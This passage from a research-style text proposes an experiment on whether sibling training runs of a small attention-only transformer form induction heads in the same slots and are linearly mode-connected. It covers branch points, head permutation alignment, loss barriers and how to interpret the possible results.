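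Reordering one sibling's heads removes this barrier in the toy example, but it doesn't help in the last row of the table. Flipping the signs of both matrices leaves every score unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, but the flipped and unflipped weights average to zero at the midpoint. More generally, transforming a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the matching inverse leaves the scores unchanged. Siblings are unlikely to differ this way if the head had already begun to develop when they branched.

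In a real network, a slot without an induction head usually does something else, such as predicting common combinations of tokens. Its weights would add unrelated terms to the score, so the toy calculation gives only a rough idea of how much harm averaging does.

Kazemian and colleagues also describe two ways to build the first layer of a more general induction circuit. One uses a separate head for each earlier token the circuit needs, and the other uses a single head followed by a small network that sorts out what the head collected. Reordering heads can't turn one into the other, so a barrier that remains after alignment may come from a difference in design.

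### A branching experiment that would decide the matter

The parent run could be a two-layer, attention-only transformer like the one of Wang and colleagues. This has no ordinary layers of hidden units between its attention layers, so there is less to align. The useful branch points are:

| Branch point | What the parent has at that step | What the siblings still have to form |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Random weights | Everything |
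| Before the first part | No previous-token head | Both parts |
| Between the parts | A previous-token head, but no induction head | Induction heads |
| Between induction heads, if the parent forms several | At least one induction head | The remaining heads |
| After all of them | The complete circuit | Nothing |

The first row isn't strictly necessary for studying the transition, but it tests whether the initial weights determine which heads become induction heads. Five siblings at each branch point give ten pairs to compare. All siblings should train for the same number of further steps, long enough for those from initialization to form the whole circuit and then settle. A constant learning rate is simplest, because siblings from different branch points then train under the same conditions.

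Measuring loss only on ordinary text could miss a broken circuit. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed in the in-context learning score was only about a quarter of a nat, so an averaged network that has lost its induction heads may have only slightly higher loss. Repeated random tokens are a much more sensitive test. With the 5,000-token vocabulary of Wang and colleagues, guessing gives a loss of about 8.5 nats per token, and a network with working induction heads should do far better on the second half of the sequence. It makes sense to report the barrier on both.

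*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar experiment on image classifiers that also measures how sharply the loss curves along the line between siblings. Part of the line can have equally low loss but sharper curvature, and the paper argues that training noise tends to keep a network away from such places. In its experiments, these entropic barriers mattered more later in training. Siblings might therefore rarely cross between two regions even when the straight line joining them has no loss barrier.

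The experimenter should measure each barrier three times: with the siblings as they are, after reordering the heads, and after also aligning the queries and keys within each head. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that networks usually need either a shared early history or this kind of alignment to be linearly connected. Siblings share an early history, and comparing the three barriers would show how much shared history each branch point provides.

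The eight heads in one layer can be arranged in 40,320 ways, few enough to try them all. The two layers together have about 1.6 billion combinations, so the experimenter would match heads by their behavior first. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) includes tests over all head permutations in two- and six-layer transformers, and tests on a 12-layer GPT-2.

The experimenter should also record which heads have the highest previous-token and prefix-matching scores in each sibling. Removing heads one at a time doesn't reliably find them. When Singh and colleagues removed Head 3, accuracy was still about 98%, because the weaker induction heads made up for it. Keeping only Head 3 gave about the same accuracy. Switching on one head at a time showed much more clearly what each could do.

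If siblings chose their strongest induction head at random from eight slots, any two would agree 12.5% of the time, and all five would agree about once in 4,000 sets. The main results would mean different things:

- If the siblings from initialization already use the same slots and have no barrier, the initial weights settled the location of the circuit. Training noise had no part in it.
- If siblings disagree when they branch before the previous-token head but agree when they branch after it, the choice of induction head was made while the first part formed, before the model's ability to use earlier text had jumped. This would be the clearest case for early commitment.
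- If siblings from between the parts still use different slots, the choice stayed open until the transition itself. A barrier that then vanishes after reordering would mean that SGD noise decided only where the circuit went and not what it computes.
- If a barrier remains after full alignment, the number of induction heads is the first thing to compare, since Wang and colleagues saw it vary between seeds.

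The line from the branch point to a descendant needs particular care. As another toy calculation, suppose a slot contributes nothing at the branch point and has a score of 8 at the end. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the query and key weights are both $\alpha$ times their final size, so the score is $8\alpha^2$. With 99 other tokens with scores of 0, attention to the correct token reaches one half only when $\alpha$ is about 0.76. The loss would stay near its starting value for most of the line and then drop quickly.

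Both $B_{\text{line}}$ and $B_{\text{mean}}$ would be well above zero in this case, even though the loss never rises. For this comparison, the experimenter should also report whether the loss along the line exceeds the loss at the branch point. If it doesn't, the barrier shows only that the circuit works once its parts are strong enough, and isn't evidence that the network had to leave its region to form the circuit.

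A pilot would need very little compute. Singh and colleagues report that a standard training run on their character task took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Five siblings from each of five branch points would therefore take roughly three hours, though the further training needed for late branches could add to this. Models trained on this task form several induction heads in an abrupt transition, which is enough to test the alignment procedure and measure how often siblings disagree. The task can't show how early a model trained on ordinary text becomes stable, because no other function competes for the heads.
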